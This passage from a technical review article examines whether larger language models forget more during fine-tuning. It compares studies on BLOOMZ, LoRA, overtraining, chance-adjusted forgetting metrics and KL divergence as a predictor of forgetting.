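There are two reasons to expect larger models to forget more. They know more to begin with, so fine-tuning has more to damage. Full fine-tuning also updates every weight, and a larger model has more weights that can drift from their original values. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the trend that these arguments predict. Among models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones mostly lost a bigger share of their general abilities. (A journal version of the paper followed in 2025.)

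### Five new tasks for BLOOMZ and mT0

Luo and colleagues compared sizes within two families of models, BLOOMZ (1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters) and mT0 (1.2 and 3.7 billion). BLOOMZ is a decoder-only model, so one stack of layers handles both the prompt and the answer, while mT0 is an encoder-decoder model with a separate stack for each. Their developers had already trained both families to follow instructions, using similar data.

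Each model learned five tasks in the same fixed order:

1. Rewrite a text in simpler words.
2. Reply to someone who describes an emotional experience.
3. Write the question that a long passage answers.
4. Explain a judgement, such as why two sentences are unrelated.
5. Write a headline that meets a constraint, such as containing a given word.

The researchers trained every model size on 100,000 examples, with three passes over the data and a constant learning rate of 0.00002. The models received no data from earlier tasks while training on a new one. After each task, they were tested on abilities that none of the five tasks teaches. The tests were MMLU for domain knowledge, six benchmarks for reasoning, and questions from school English exams for reading comprehension.

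Their forgetting metric, FG, is the average percentage fall from a model's original score:

$$FG = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0^e - R_m^e}{R_0^e} \times 100\%$$

Here $E$ is the set of tests in one category, $N$ is the number of new tasks (five), $R_0^e$ is the model's original score on test $e$, and $R_m^e$ is its score after the $m$-th task. FG averages the drop in score after each of the five tasks, so it is usually smaller than the drop after the last one. For example, the largest BLOOMZ had lost about 23% of its domain-knowledge score after the fifth task, but its FG is 18.37%.

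| Model | Domain knowledge, start | End | FG | Reading comprehension, start | End | FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.19 | 23.84 | 9.54 | 36.77 | 27.28 | 18.04 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 28.72 | 24.52 | 10.72 | 42.65 | 30.09 | 24.29 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.04 | 24.29 | 14.63 | 48.29 | 31.38 | 27.56 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.08 | 25.61 | 18.37 | 48.79 | 33.05 | 26.75 |
| mT0 1.2B | 26.82 | 22.47 | 9.18 | 35.06 | 29.54 | 17.45 |
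| mT0 3.7B | 30.99 | 20.14 | 20.15 | 41.10 | 30.45 | 28.42 |

In domain knowledge, FG rises with each increase in model size. In reasoning, it also rises with size, except for a small dip between the first two BLOOMZ models. The FG values for reasoning are 6.73, 6.48, 11.09 and 13.62 for the four BLOOMZ models, and 7.75 and 16.73 for the two mT0 models.

A flaw in the set-up probably made forgetting appear to grow less with size than it does. The researchers trained the smallest models, which have around 1 billion parameters, on four processors and the rest on eight, with the same number of examples per processor. The smallest models therefore took twice as many update steps over the same data, which should have made them forget more.

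### More to lose

Luo and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models starting with higher scores. All sizes end up with similar scores, so the larger models fall further. On domain knowledge, the BLOOMZ models all finish within two points of each other and close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the smallest model had very little to lose. This explanation does not establish how much of the trend would remain after correcting for guessing.

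The reading-comprehension scores support this explanation. BLOOMZ's starting score barely changes from 3 to 7.1 billion parameters (48.29 and 48.79), and FG doesn't rise either. Here, forgetting followed the starting score more closely than it followed size.

Even if the explanation is right, the loss matters to anyone who pays for a larger model, because fine-tuning can remove a large part of its advantage. After fine-tuning on the five tasks, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ's lead over the 1.1-billion-parameter one fell from 5.9 points to 1.8 in domain knowledge, from 12.0 to 5.8 in reading comprehension, and from 11.8 to 7.3 in reasoning. The larger model still scored higher in all three categories, so these results are no reason to choose the smaller one.

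A higher starting score can't explain the whole result for mT0, because the larger model finished below the smaller one in both domain knowledge (20.14 against 22.47) and reasoning (38.39 against 40.22). The domain-knowledge gap is hard to interpret because both scores are below chance. The reasoning gap is the best evidence in the paper that greater size itself did harm, though it comes from one pair of models and one task order.

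Luo and colleagues also compared four models of about 7 billion parameters, and forgetting varied more among them than it did across the sizes of BLOOMZ:

| Model | Domain knowledge FG | Reasoning FG | Reading comprehension FG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 13.54 | 6.67 | 12.00 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 18.37 | 13.62 | 26.75 |
| LLaMA 7B | 34.57 | 31.33 | 31.72 |
| Alpaca 7B | 18.14 | 7.56 | 10.31 |

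BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM with extra instruction training, which raised its starting scores, and it forgot more than BLOOM did. Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with extra instruction training, also started slightly higher than the original but forgot much less. The starting score therefore can't be the only factor in how much a model forgets. Luo and colleagues think that earlier training on varied instructions can protect a model, and mixing 10,000 of Alpaca's training examples into the new tasks reduced LLaMA's losses. On the humanities part of MMLU, LLaMA fell from 34.7% to 26.8% without the mixed-in examples and to 30% with them.

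The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models, and they warn that models with 70 billion or more parameters might behave differently, because a larger model may need smaller changes to its parameters to fit a new task. If so, updating more weights would not necessarily cause more drift.

### Drift and the number of trained parameters

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, measured how forgetting depends on the number of parameters that fine-tuning updates. All the main experiments used one model, Llama 2 7B chat, with LoRA adapters of six ranks from 8 to 256. An adapter's parameter count is proportional to its rank, so the number of trained parameters ranged from about 20 million to 640 million. Training lasted 260 steps of 32 examples each. The data were either OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5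 and GPT-4, or news articles published after Meta had trained the model.

Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as disagreement with the original model. The metric is the fine-tuned model's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles, using the original model's next-token predictions as targets instead of the actual next tokens. Measuring disagreement catches changes that accuracy can miss. In one test, 200 steps of fine-tuning on OpenOrca lowered accuracy on science questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on 67.2% of them.

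With $P$ for the number of trained parameters and $T$ for the number of update steps, the fitted law has this form:

$$L_f(P, T) = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are positive constants, fitted separately for each dataset. As $P$ or $T$ grows, the bracket shrinks and $L_f$ rises toward $s$. The constant $s$ makes this a "shifted" power law. The original model doesn't give its own predictions a probability of 1, so the metric is above zero even without fine-tuning, and a shift of this kind is needed to account for that.

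Trained parameters have a weak effect in this formula. The following values come from simple arithmetic with the rounded constants for OpenOrca:

| Adapter rank | Trained parameters | Steps | Predicted $L_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 million | 130 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 20 million | 260 | 0.873 |
| 256 | 640 million | 260 | 0.918 |

Training 32 times as many parameters adds about 0.045, roughly as much as doubling the number of steps. The constants for the news articles give a similar result.

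### Why people misread the law

$P$, the number of fine-tuned parameters, is easy to mistake for model size. The pretraining scaling laws that Kalajdzievski used as a template have the size of the whole model in its place, and in full fine-tuning the two numbers are nearly the same.

Kalajdzievski cites Luo and colleagues for the claim that larger models forget more, then comments on the cause of "the higher forgetting of larger models" as if the paper's own results were relevant. But none of its experiments varied model size. Kalajdzievski chose LoRA partly to avoid the pretraining differences that often come with a change in model size.

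Using a larger model differs from training a larger adapter on the same model, because a larger model also has more knowledge, different internal representations and perhaps more spare capacity. In the full fine-tuning runs by Bethune and colleagues, the number of trained parameters increased with model size and forgetting fell, so any harm from training more parameters was smaller than the benefit of a larger model.

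Kalajdzievski attributes the supposed effect of size to larger models learning the new data better. In the LoRA experiments, better learning did go with more forgetting. A straight line relating forgetting to loss on the new data accounted for 94.5% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97.4% on the news articles.

This explanation doesn't fit the BLOOMZ results very well. After training, the 3-billion- and 7.1-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on the dialogue task (53.27 and 53.30) and the question-writing task (59.72 and 59.69), but the larger one had forgotten more domain knowledge. These scores only measure similarity to sample answers, so the two models could still have differed in loss.

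The straight line also fit poorly when Kalajdzievski tried other fine-tuning methods, accounting for only 18.5% of the variation. Two of the methods, one that trains only the top three layers and one that trains just 1.1 million parameters, caused more forgetting than the line predicted, so updating fewer parameters does not reliably prevent forgetting. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, but only 16 after training on OpenOrca with the rank-8 adapter, which has about 0.3% as many parameters as the model.

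### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested the drift argument more rigorously in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by also measuring how well each model learned the new skill. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, using LoRA at three ranks or full fine-tuning. Retention in the table is the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and school science, and all figures are percentages after 20 billion tokens.

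| What they trained | Coding score | Retention after code | Math score | Retention after math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 | 16.3 | 62.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| All weights | 26.3 | 54.5 | 29.3 | 61.8 |

The code results fit the drift argument. Each increase in trained parameters brought more learning and more forgetting, and the move to full fine-tuning added by far the most forgetting. In mathematics, full fine-tuning produced much more learning than the largest adapter but no more forgetting. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which may be why training on them caused so little forgetting.

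Learning less doesn't seem to fully explain why LoRA forgets less. In a second experiment, which used coding questions and answers instead of raw code, rank-256 LoRA reached a coding score of 49.8% after four passes over the data and retained 63.1% on the general benchmarks. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7%, and by then its retention had fallen to 44.6%. With mathematical questions and answers, however, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

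*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning when both fit the new task equally well, but can forget more when the learning rate is high. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA still substantially reduced performance on the original material, and a penalty on changes to sensitive weights recovered about four percentage points.

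Updating more parameters often increases forgetting in a model of fixed size, though not for every kind of new data. Biderman and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models and left the effect of model size to later work.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Longer pretraining can also give a model more to forget. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this at a fixed size with copies of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the same assistant-style answers and chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task.

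Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this reversal "catastrophic overtraining".

The reversal did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That amount is about 3,000 tokens per parameter for the 1-billion-parameter model but about 430 for a 7-billion-parameter one. If the reversal depends on tokens per parameter, the larger model would need about 21 trillion tokens to reach the same point. This evidence suggests that a larger model can have more pretraining before the reversal begins, which counts against the idea that size itself makes models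 fragile. But developers often give larger models more pretraining data, which could cancel some of the advantage.

The saved copies came from a single training run whose learning rate kept changing, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained small models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then changed the finished models in two ways and measured how much worse they performed on web text like the pretraining data.

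First, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise worsened its predictions on web text. Second, they fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and sentiment classification. At a fixed learning rate, the damage again grew with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning moved the weights about the same distance regardless of pretraining length, so a similar change did more harm in models with more pretraining.

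Greater sensitivity doesn't always leave a model worse off, because longer pretraining also gives it a better start. In these experiments, the loss after fine-tuning first fell as pretraining got longer, then rose once the extra damage outweighed the extra knowledge. At higher learning rates, the loss began to rise after less pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for the new task prevented the rise on some datasets, but not for mathematics, code or two of the classification tasks.

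### Why more knowledge can mean more damage

Springer and colleagues explain the turning point with a network of two linear layers that learns to imitate a fixed $d \times d$ matrix. The matrix breaks down into separate patterns, or features, with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$. From a small starting point, gradient descent learns these features one at a time, strongest first. Suppose that pretraining stops after $n$ features and someone then adds random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. Compared with stopping one feature earlier, the expected loss after the noise changes by about

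$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the error added by learning the feature, because the weights that carry it also amplify the noise. The second term is the error removed by learning it, which is $\sigma_n^2$. As the features get weaker, the removed error shrinks faster than the added error. Once $\sigma_n$ is less than $2d\gamma^2$, each new feature makes the final result worse. For example, if $2d\gamma^2 = 1$, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25.

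The damage from noise also grows with $d$, the width of the network, if every weight receives the same amount of noise. This somewhat supports the claim that more parameters allow more drift. But fine-tuning does not change weights at random, and a wider network may need a smaller change to each weight. Springer and colleagues did not use the formula to compare networks of different widths. In this toy problem, a wider network would also have more features to learn.

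They prove a related result for fine-tuning, assuming the new task needs the same features at greater strengths. Fine-tuning then shifts each feature the model has learned, so a model with more features loses more of its pretraining performance. Limiting how far the weights can move delays the turning point, but the model then learns less of the new task.

The image experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their networks' forgetting frontiers kept improving throughout pretraining. But Springer and colleagues also found that longer pretraining helped up to a point, and the image networks may never have reached that point. Ramasesh and colleagues also measured accuracy on a task learned during fine-tuning, whereas Springer and colleagues measured damage to what the models had learned in pretraining. No experiment here tracks both measures in the same model over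 a pretraining run long enough to settle the matter.

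## Why the studies disagree: what is measured and what is held fixed

Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forget less, while Luo and colleagues found that they forget more. Part of the disagreement arises because Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the percentage fall in multiple-choice scores. If most of a small model's score comes from lucky guesses, that score can't fall very far. The result can also reverse depending on what researchers keep equal across model sizes, such as the number of training steps, the learning rate or the performance on the new task.

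### Counting the answers that change

A model's average score can stay the same while it loses some facts and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared each model's answers question by question. Raw forgetting $F$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer $B$ is the share that go from wrong to right. If $a_0$ is accuracy before training and $a_1$ accuracy after it, then

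$$a_0 - a_1 = F - B$$

An average score shows only the difference between a model's gains and its losses. For example, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B went through instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), 8.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 11.0% from wrong to right, after a correction for guessing. Its average score would have shown an improvement and no forgetting. Luo and colleagues published only averages, so their forgetting metric misses any loss that a gain on other questions cancelled out.

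### Taking out the lucky guesses

Some of these changes are due to luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions. Three quarters of its guesses are wrong, and it got 60% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on 80% of them. It guessed correctly on 20% of the questions and knew the answers to the other 20%.

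In general, a model with accuracy $a$ gets $1-a$ of the questions wrong, and these are a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its guesses. The number of lucky guesses is $1/(k-1)$ times the number of unlucky ones, so the share of questions it gets right by luck is

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

The share it truly knows is what remains of its accuracy:

$$s = a - x = \frac{ka - 1}{k-1}$$

Harmon and colleagues set $s$ to zero when a model scores below chance, because the formula then gives a negative number. They use "ceiling" for the value of $s$ before training, because a model can't forget more than it knew.

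For flips from right to wrong, they multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it, and subtract the product from the raw count:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

$F_{\text{true}}$ is chance-adjusted forgetting. For a model that knows nothing before or after training, the formula subtracts the right amount.

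The formula subtracts too little for models that know more. It counts a correctly guessed question as no more likely than any other to go wrong the next time, but a model that doesn't know the answer will miss it three times out of four. A model that scores 80% before and after training and has forgotten nothing guesses on 26.7% of the questions, so about 5% of all its answers should change from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, and the other 3.7% looks like forgetting. This error is largest, at 4.7%, when accuracy is 62.5%, and shrinks as accuracy rises from there, so it could make a more accurate model look as if it forgot less.

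Harmon and colleagues partly guarded against lucky guesses. They ran each test at least three times and also calculated forgetting from only the questions on which two runs agreed. These results correlated closely with the chance-adjusted ones, and the overall trends stayed the same.

The share of questions answered from knowledge rather than by guessing can also change by a different amount than the count of flips. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with no answers changing from wrong to right. The flip formula subtracts 2 points from the raw 10, leaving 8. (The paper's worked example gives about 6%, which doesn't match its own formula.) The share answered from knowledge falls from 73.3% to 60%, a drop of 13.3 points. It falls further than accuracy because the model still gets a quarter of the forgotten answers right by chance.

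### Luo's scores after the correction

Counting flips requires the answers to individual questions, but the formula for $s$ needs only average scores, which Luo and colleagues published. The table shows $s$ for their domain-knowledge and reading-comprehension tests, with $k = 4$. The values are calculated from the scores at the start and end of the five-task sequence and don't appear in their paper.

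| Model | Domain knowledge, truly known at start | At end | Share lost | Reading, truly known at start | At end | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 2.9% | 0 | 100% | 15.7% | 3.0% | 81% |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 5.0% | 0 | 100% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 71% |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 6.7% | 0 | 100% | 31.1% | 8.5% | 73% |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 10.8% | 0.8% | 92% | 31.7% | 10.7% | 66% |
| mT0 1.2B | 2.4% | 0 | 100% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 55% |
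| mT0 3.7B | 8.0% | 0 | 100% | 21.5% | 7.3% | 66% |

The correction removes the trend with size for BLOOMZ in domain knowledge and mostly reverses it in reading comprehension. The four BLOOMZ models, from smallest to largest, lost 26%, 29%, 35% and 32% of their reading scores without the correction, and 81%, 71%, 73% and 66% with it.

The reason is easy to see when both scores are at or above chance, because the share lost simplifies to

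$$\frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - 1/k}$$

Luo and colleagues' metric has the same kind of numerator but divides by the whole starting score $a_0$, including the 25 points expected from guessing alone. The smallest BLOOMZ model's starting score in domain knowledge was 27.19, which is 2.19 points above guessing.

This matters so much in domain knowledge that the published trend is close to what total forgetting would produce. If every BLOOMZ model had forgotten everything and were guessing, the scores would have fallen by 8%, 13%, 17% and 24%, from the smallest model to the largest. They actually fell by 12%, 15%, 19% and 23%. The rising percentages are therefore not evidence that the larger models were more prone to forgetting, because their scores had further to fall before reaching chance level.

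The recalculation doesn't prove that the larger models were more robust, though. In domain knowledge, even the largest BLOOMZ finished only 0.6 points above guessing, too small a lead to support any conclusion about what it retained. Once a score falls to the level of guessing, the test also can't measure any further loss, so two models can score the same even if one forgets much more easily than the other.

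The assumption of even guessing is also doubtful. The larger mT0 finished at 20.14% in domain knowledge, nearly five points below the 25% that even guessing would give, on a test with thousands of questions. A bias toward certain answer letters could cause this, and such biases may differ between models. The reading scores are a better basis for comparison because all of them stayed above 25%, but they are still averages from one run with one order of tasks.

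Some of the original evidence still holds. The larger mT0 lost a bigger share of its reading ability than the smaller one, and the trend that Luo and colleagues reported on the reasoning tests stands. Those tests combine questions with different numbers of options, so no single value of $k$ fits them.

The larger BLOOMZ models also lost more in absolute terms. In reading comprehension, the truly known share fell by 12.7 points in the smallest model and 21.0 points in the largest. The drop in points measures how much ability fine-tuning destroys, but the proportion of that knowledge lost is a better measure of whether a given piece of knowledge is safer in a larger model. That proportion was mostly lower in the larger BLOOMZ models.

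### Size has a small effect across post-training

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, covering common kinds of post-training (any training after pretraining). They mostly tested models that other developers had released. This makes the results realistic, but it prevented them from keeping the training recipe the same across model sizes.

The table gives chance-adjusted forgetting as a percentage of all questions. The brackets show the share of truly known answers that the model lost, calculated here from the published figures as forgetting divided by the ceiling.

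| Kind of training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 8.5 (17) | 8.2 (14) | 8.0 (11) | 6.7 (9) |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.0 (27) | 10.9 (19) | 8.9 (13) | 8.4 (12) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 (13) | 7.6 (13) | 8.0 (11) | 6.4 (9) |
| Light reasoning training, s1.1 | not tested | 7.7 (12) | 5.3 (7) | 3.9 (5) |

Light reasoning training means fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on a small number of worked solutions. In both this and instruction tuning, forgetting fell with each increase in model size. In further pretraining on code, forgetting rose between 3 and 14 billion parameters and then fell. Harmon and colleagues call the effect of size there marginal, but the points alone hardly support even a marginal effect. The share of known answers lost is stronger evidence that larger models forget less, since it fell from the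 smallest model to the largest in all four rows.

In ordinary instruction tuning, the effect of model size on forgetting is small in percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 8.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.7%, and the flaw in the flip formula could explain part of this 1.8-point gap. If every question had four options and the models guessed evenly, the formula would wrongly count about 4.7 points of luck as forgetting in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger one. That 0.9-point difference would account for half of the gap. The flaw couldn't explain most of the larger gap for the Coder models, which went from 13.0% to 8.4%.

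Individual subjects don't always follow the average. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting in logic fell from 10.9% at 3 billion parameters to 4.6% at 32 billion. In the category labeled "knowledge", it was 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3%, from the smallest model to the largest. Even as a share of what the models knew, the larger models forgot more than the smallest. The category mixes general-knowledge questions from MMLU with story comprehension and object counting, so it isn't a clean test of factual memory. Still, someone could find support for either side of the dispute by choosing which subjects to test.

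How the models were prompted also affected the results. The researchers gave base models (those without instruction tuning) a few example questions first and gave instruction-tuned models instructions instead, so the instruction-tuning figures reflect a change in prompt as well as in weights. When they tested models without the examples after further pretraining, forgetting appeared much larger, largely because code models answered in the wrong format. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be lost access to an answer rather than lost knowledge.

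### Heavy reasoning training

The link between model size and forgetting is weakest when developers train an instruction-tuned model heavily on reasoning. Harmon and colleagues found that no single factor, whether model size, amount of data or choice of starting model, explained the results.

Several of the models they tested started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which makes the effect of the recipe easy to see. Chance-adjusted forgetting was 7.7% after training on the small s1.1 dataset, and 12.6% and 8.4% after training on two larger and broader sets of worked solutions from the OpenThinker project. It was 17.7% after training on a code dataset from Nvidia's Nemotron project. These results span 10 points at a single model size, while the biggest difference between sizes in the table above is 4.6 points.

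The most extreme results differ even more. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics forgot 28.8%, more than half of everything it had known. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, forgot only 1.3%, but it had barely improved on the mathematics it was training for, which may be why it forgot so little.

When the researchers grouped the models by training data, those trained only on mathematics or code generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Small datasets caused little forgetting, but among large ones, size did not predict how much a model forgot. The researchers conclude that the content of the data probably matters most. This fits the finding by Bethune and colleagues that mixing in pretraining text reduces forgetting. But the groups contained only a few models, which also differed in size and starting point, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mixing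 the data.

### How much new data the model has to absorb

In a controlled experiment, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* finds that the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data is a main factor in forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned models to translate between some pairs of languages and tested them on pairs that the fine-tuning data didn't include. They used two sizes of M2M, a translation model (about 0.2 and 0.6 billion parameters), and two of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion).

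These models forgot little when fine-tuned on 117,000 sentence pairs. All of them forgot more when fine-tuned on 54 million, and the M2M models lost almost all ability to translate some language pairs. The larger model in each family forgot less. The two datasets also differed in languages and quality, so the researchers tested the effect of size by taking samples of different sizes from the larger one. Most scores barely changed with 12,000 sentences per language pair, but some forgetting appeared at 120,000, and it was severe at 1.2 million.

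Two researchers could test the same pair of models and disagree about whether size matters if they fine-tune on different amounts of data. With a small dataset, neither model forgets much, so size appears to make little difference. But with a large dataset, the smaller model can forget severely while the larger one does not.

The formula that Bethune and colleagues fitted contains the same trade-off. Its damage term stays constant only if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of new text raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. With their constants for arXiv papers, this exponent is about 0.4, so ten times as much new text cancels out the benefit of a model about 2.5 times larger. The exponent may not apply to translation, but the trade-off makes comparisons of model size hard to interpret without the amount of data.

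More data usually means more training steps, and the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. The largest model in the study, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was also an exception. It was the only model to forget a lot after training on the small dataset, and only on pairs of languages that had each appeared in training but never together. Because every training example had English on one side, its output on these pairs was often in the wrong language. The share in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%.

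Writing the training instructions in the target language raised the figure to 82.0%. It also turned a loss of 6.6 points into a gain of 7.1 on a standard measure of translation quality, which has a usual maximum of about 100. The model size and the number of example sentences were the same, so whether the model appeared to forget depended on the language of the instructions.

### Equal steps, equal learning rates and equal results

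Suppose two models train on the same new task, with these made-up results:

| Training steps | Small model, new-task score | Old knowledge lost | Large model, new-task score | Old knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4 points | 70% | 5 points |
| 200 | 70% | 8 points | 80% | 9 points |

After 200 steps, the large model has lost 9 points of old knowledge and the small one 8. But when each reaches 70% on the new task, the large model has lost 5 points and the small one 8. Both comparisons are correct. The large model learns faster, so it learns more of the new task in the same number of steps, and that extra learning causes extra forgetting.

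Comparing models after the same number of training steps is useful for someone who has already fixed a training run and wants to choose a model for it. It's a poor test of whether a larger model can learn a given skill with less forgetting, because a practitioner could stop training the larger model earlier.

Using the same learning rate for every model size causes a similar problem. Developers usually choose a lower rate for larger models, so a shared rate may be higher than a large model's developers would choose. Luo and colleagues used one rate for all sizes of BLOOMZ, while Bethune and colleagues lowered it for their two largest models. Graldi and colleagues found that the rule for scaling the learning rate and initial weights with width can by itself create or remove an effect of size, so either choice can affect the comparison.

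Comparing forgetting frontiers, as Ramasesh and colleagues did, avoids some of this because it matches models on new-task performance. But it requires many training runs, and it shows the best result achievable after a lot of tuning, which may be much better than a typical run. Larger models also tend to start with a higher score on the new task, so they have less to learn. This benefits users, but it doesn't mean that larger models forget less for the same amount of new learning.

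| Study | What the researchers kept equal across sizes | Measure of forgetting | Did larger models forget less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | New-task performance, by comparing frontiers | Accuracy on the old task | Yes, after pretraining |
| Bethune and colleagues | The stopping rule (lowest loss on the new text) | Rise in pretraining loss | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Passes over the data and learning rate | Percentage fall in score | Mostly no |
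| Harmon and colleagues | The test questions; recipes varied | Chance-adjusted forgetting | Often, by a few points |

The scores that Luo and colleagues reported suggest that the equal number of passes does not explain their result for at least one pair of models. The 3-billion- and 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ models finished within two points of each other on all five new tasks, so the comparison was already close to one at equal new-task performance. The larger model had also started with less to learn. In text simplification, it rose from 45.26 to 47.24, while the smaller one rose from 37.95 to 46.72.

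The larger model forgot more domain knowledge than the 3-billion-parameter model by the study's metric, but after correcting for guessing, it lost a smaller share in both domain knowledge and reading comprehension. For this pair, how forgetting was measured explains the disagreement better than the training recipe does.

### Two models can learn equally well and forget differently

Two training runs can differ even when they perform equally well on the new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning the same model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

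The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They then tested it on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including MMLU and tests of common-sense reasoning and programming. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in old abilities.

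Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was how far the model's answers to new-task prompts had shifted from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y|x)}{p_\theta(y|x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $p_0(y|x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the fine-tuned model's. The value is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to answers that the original favored. Measuring it requires no data from old tasks, which helps because nobody can list everything a language model knows.

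They studied this most closely in a small image network. The network first learned to classify items of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, then trained further on the digits alone. It answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different patterns of answers could earn a perfect score.

A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Curves based on the size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how size was measured. Curves based on changes in internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

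The figures from Harmon and colleagues also suggest that how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Further pretraining on code changed the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 87% of their original size and caused 7.6% forgetting. The first OpenThinker model's weights changed by only 1.8%, but it forgot 12.6%. The two runs differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the argument that larger models must forget more because they have more weights that can change.

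### From correlation to cause

KL divergence and forgetting could be correlated because some other factor increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore chose training answers for the digit network that would give a perfect score with the smallest possible shift.

Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "7". The last answer is wrong because 7 is odd. The smallest change is to drop it and scale up the other two in proportion, to 0.625 and 0.375. With $q$ for the new probabilities, the shift is

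$$\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} = \log\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.22$$

Training the network to answer "8" every time would also give a perfect score, but the shift would be $\log(1/0.3)$, or about 1.2. (The numbers are made up, and this version of the divergence swaps the roles of the two models.)

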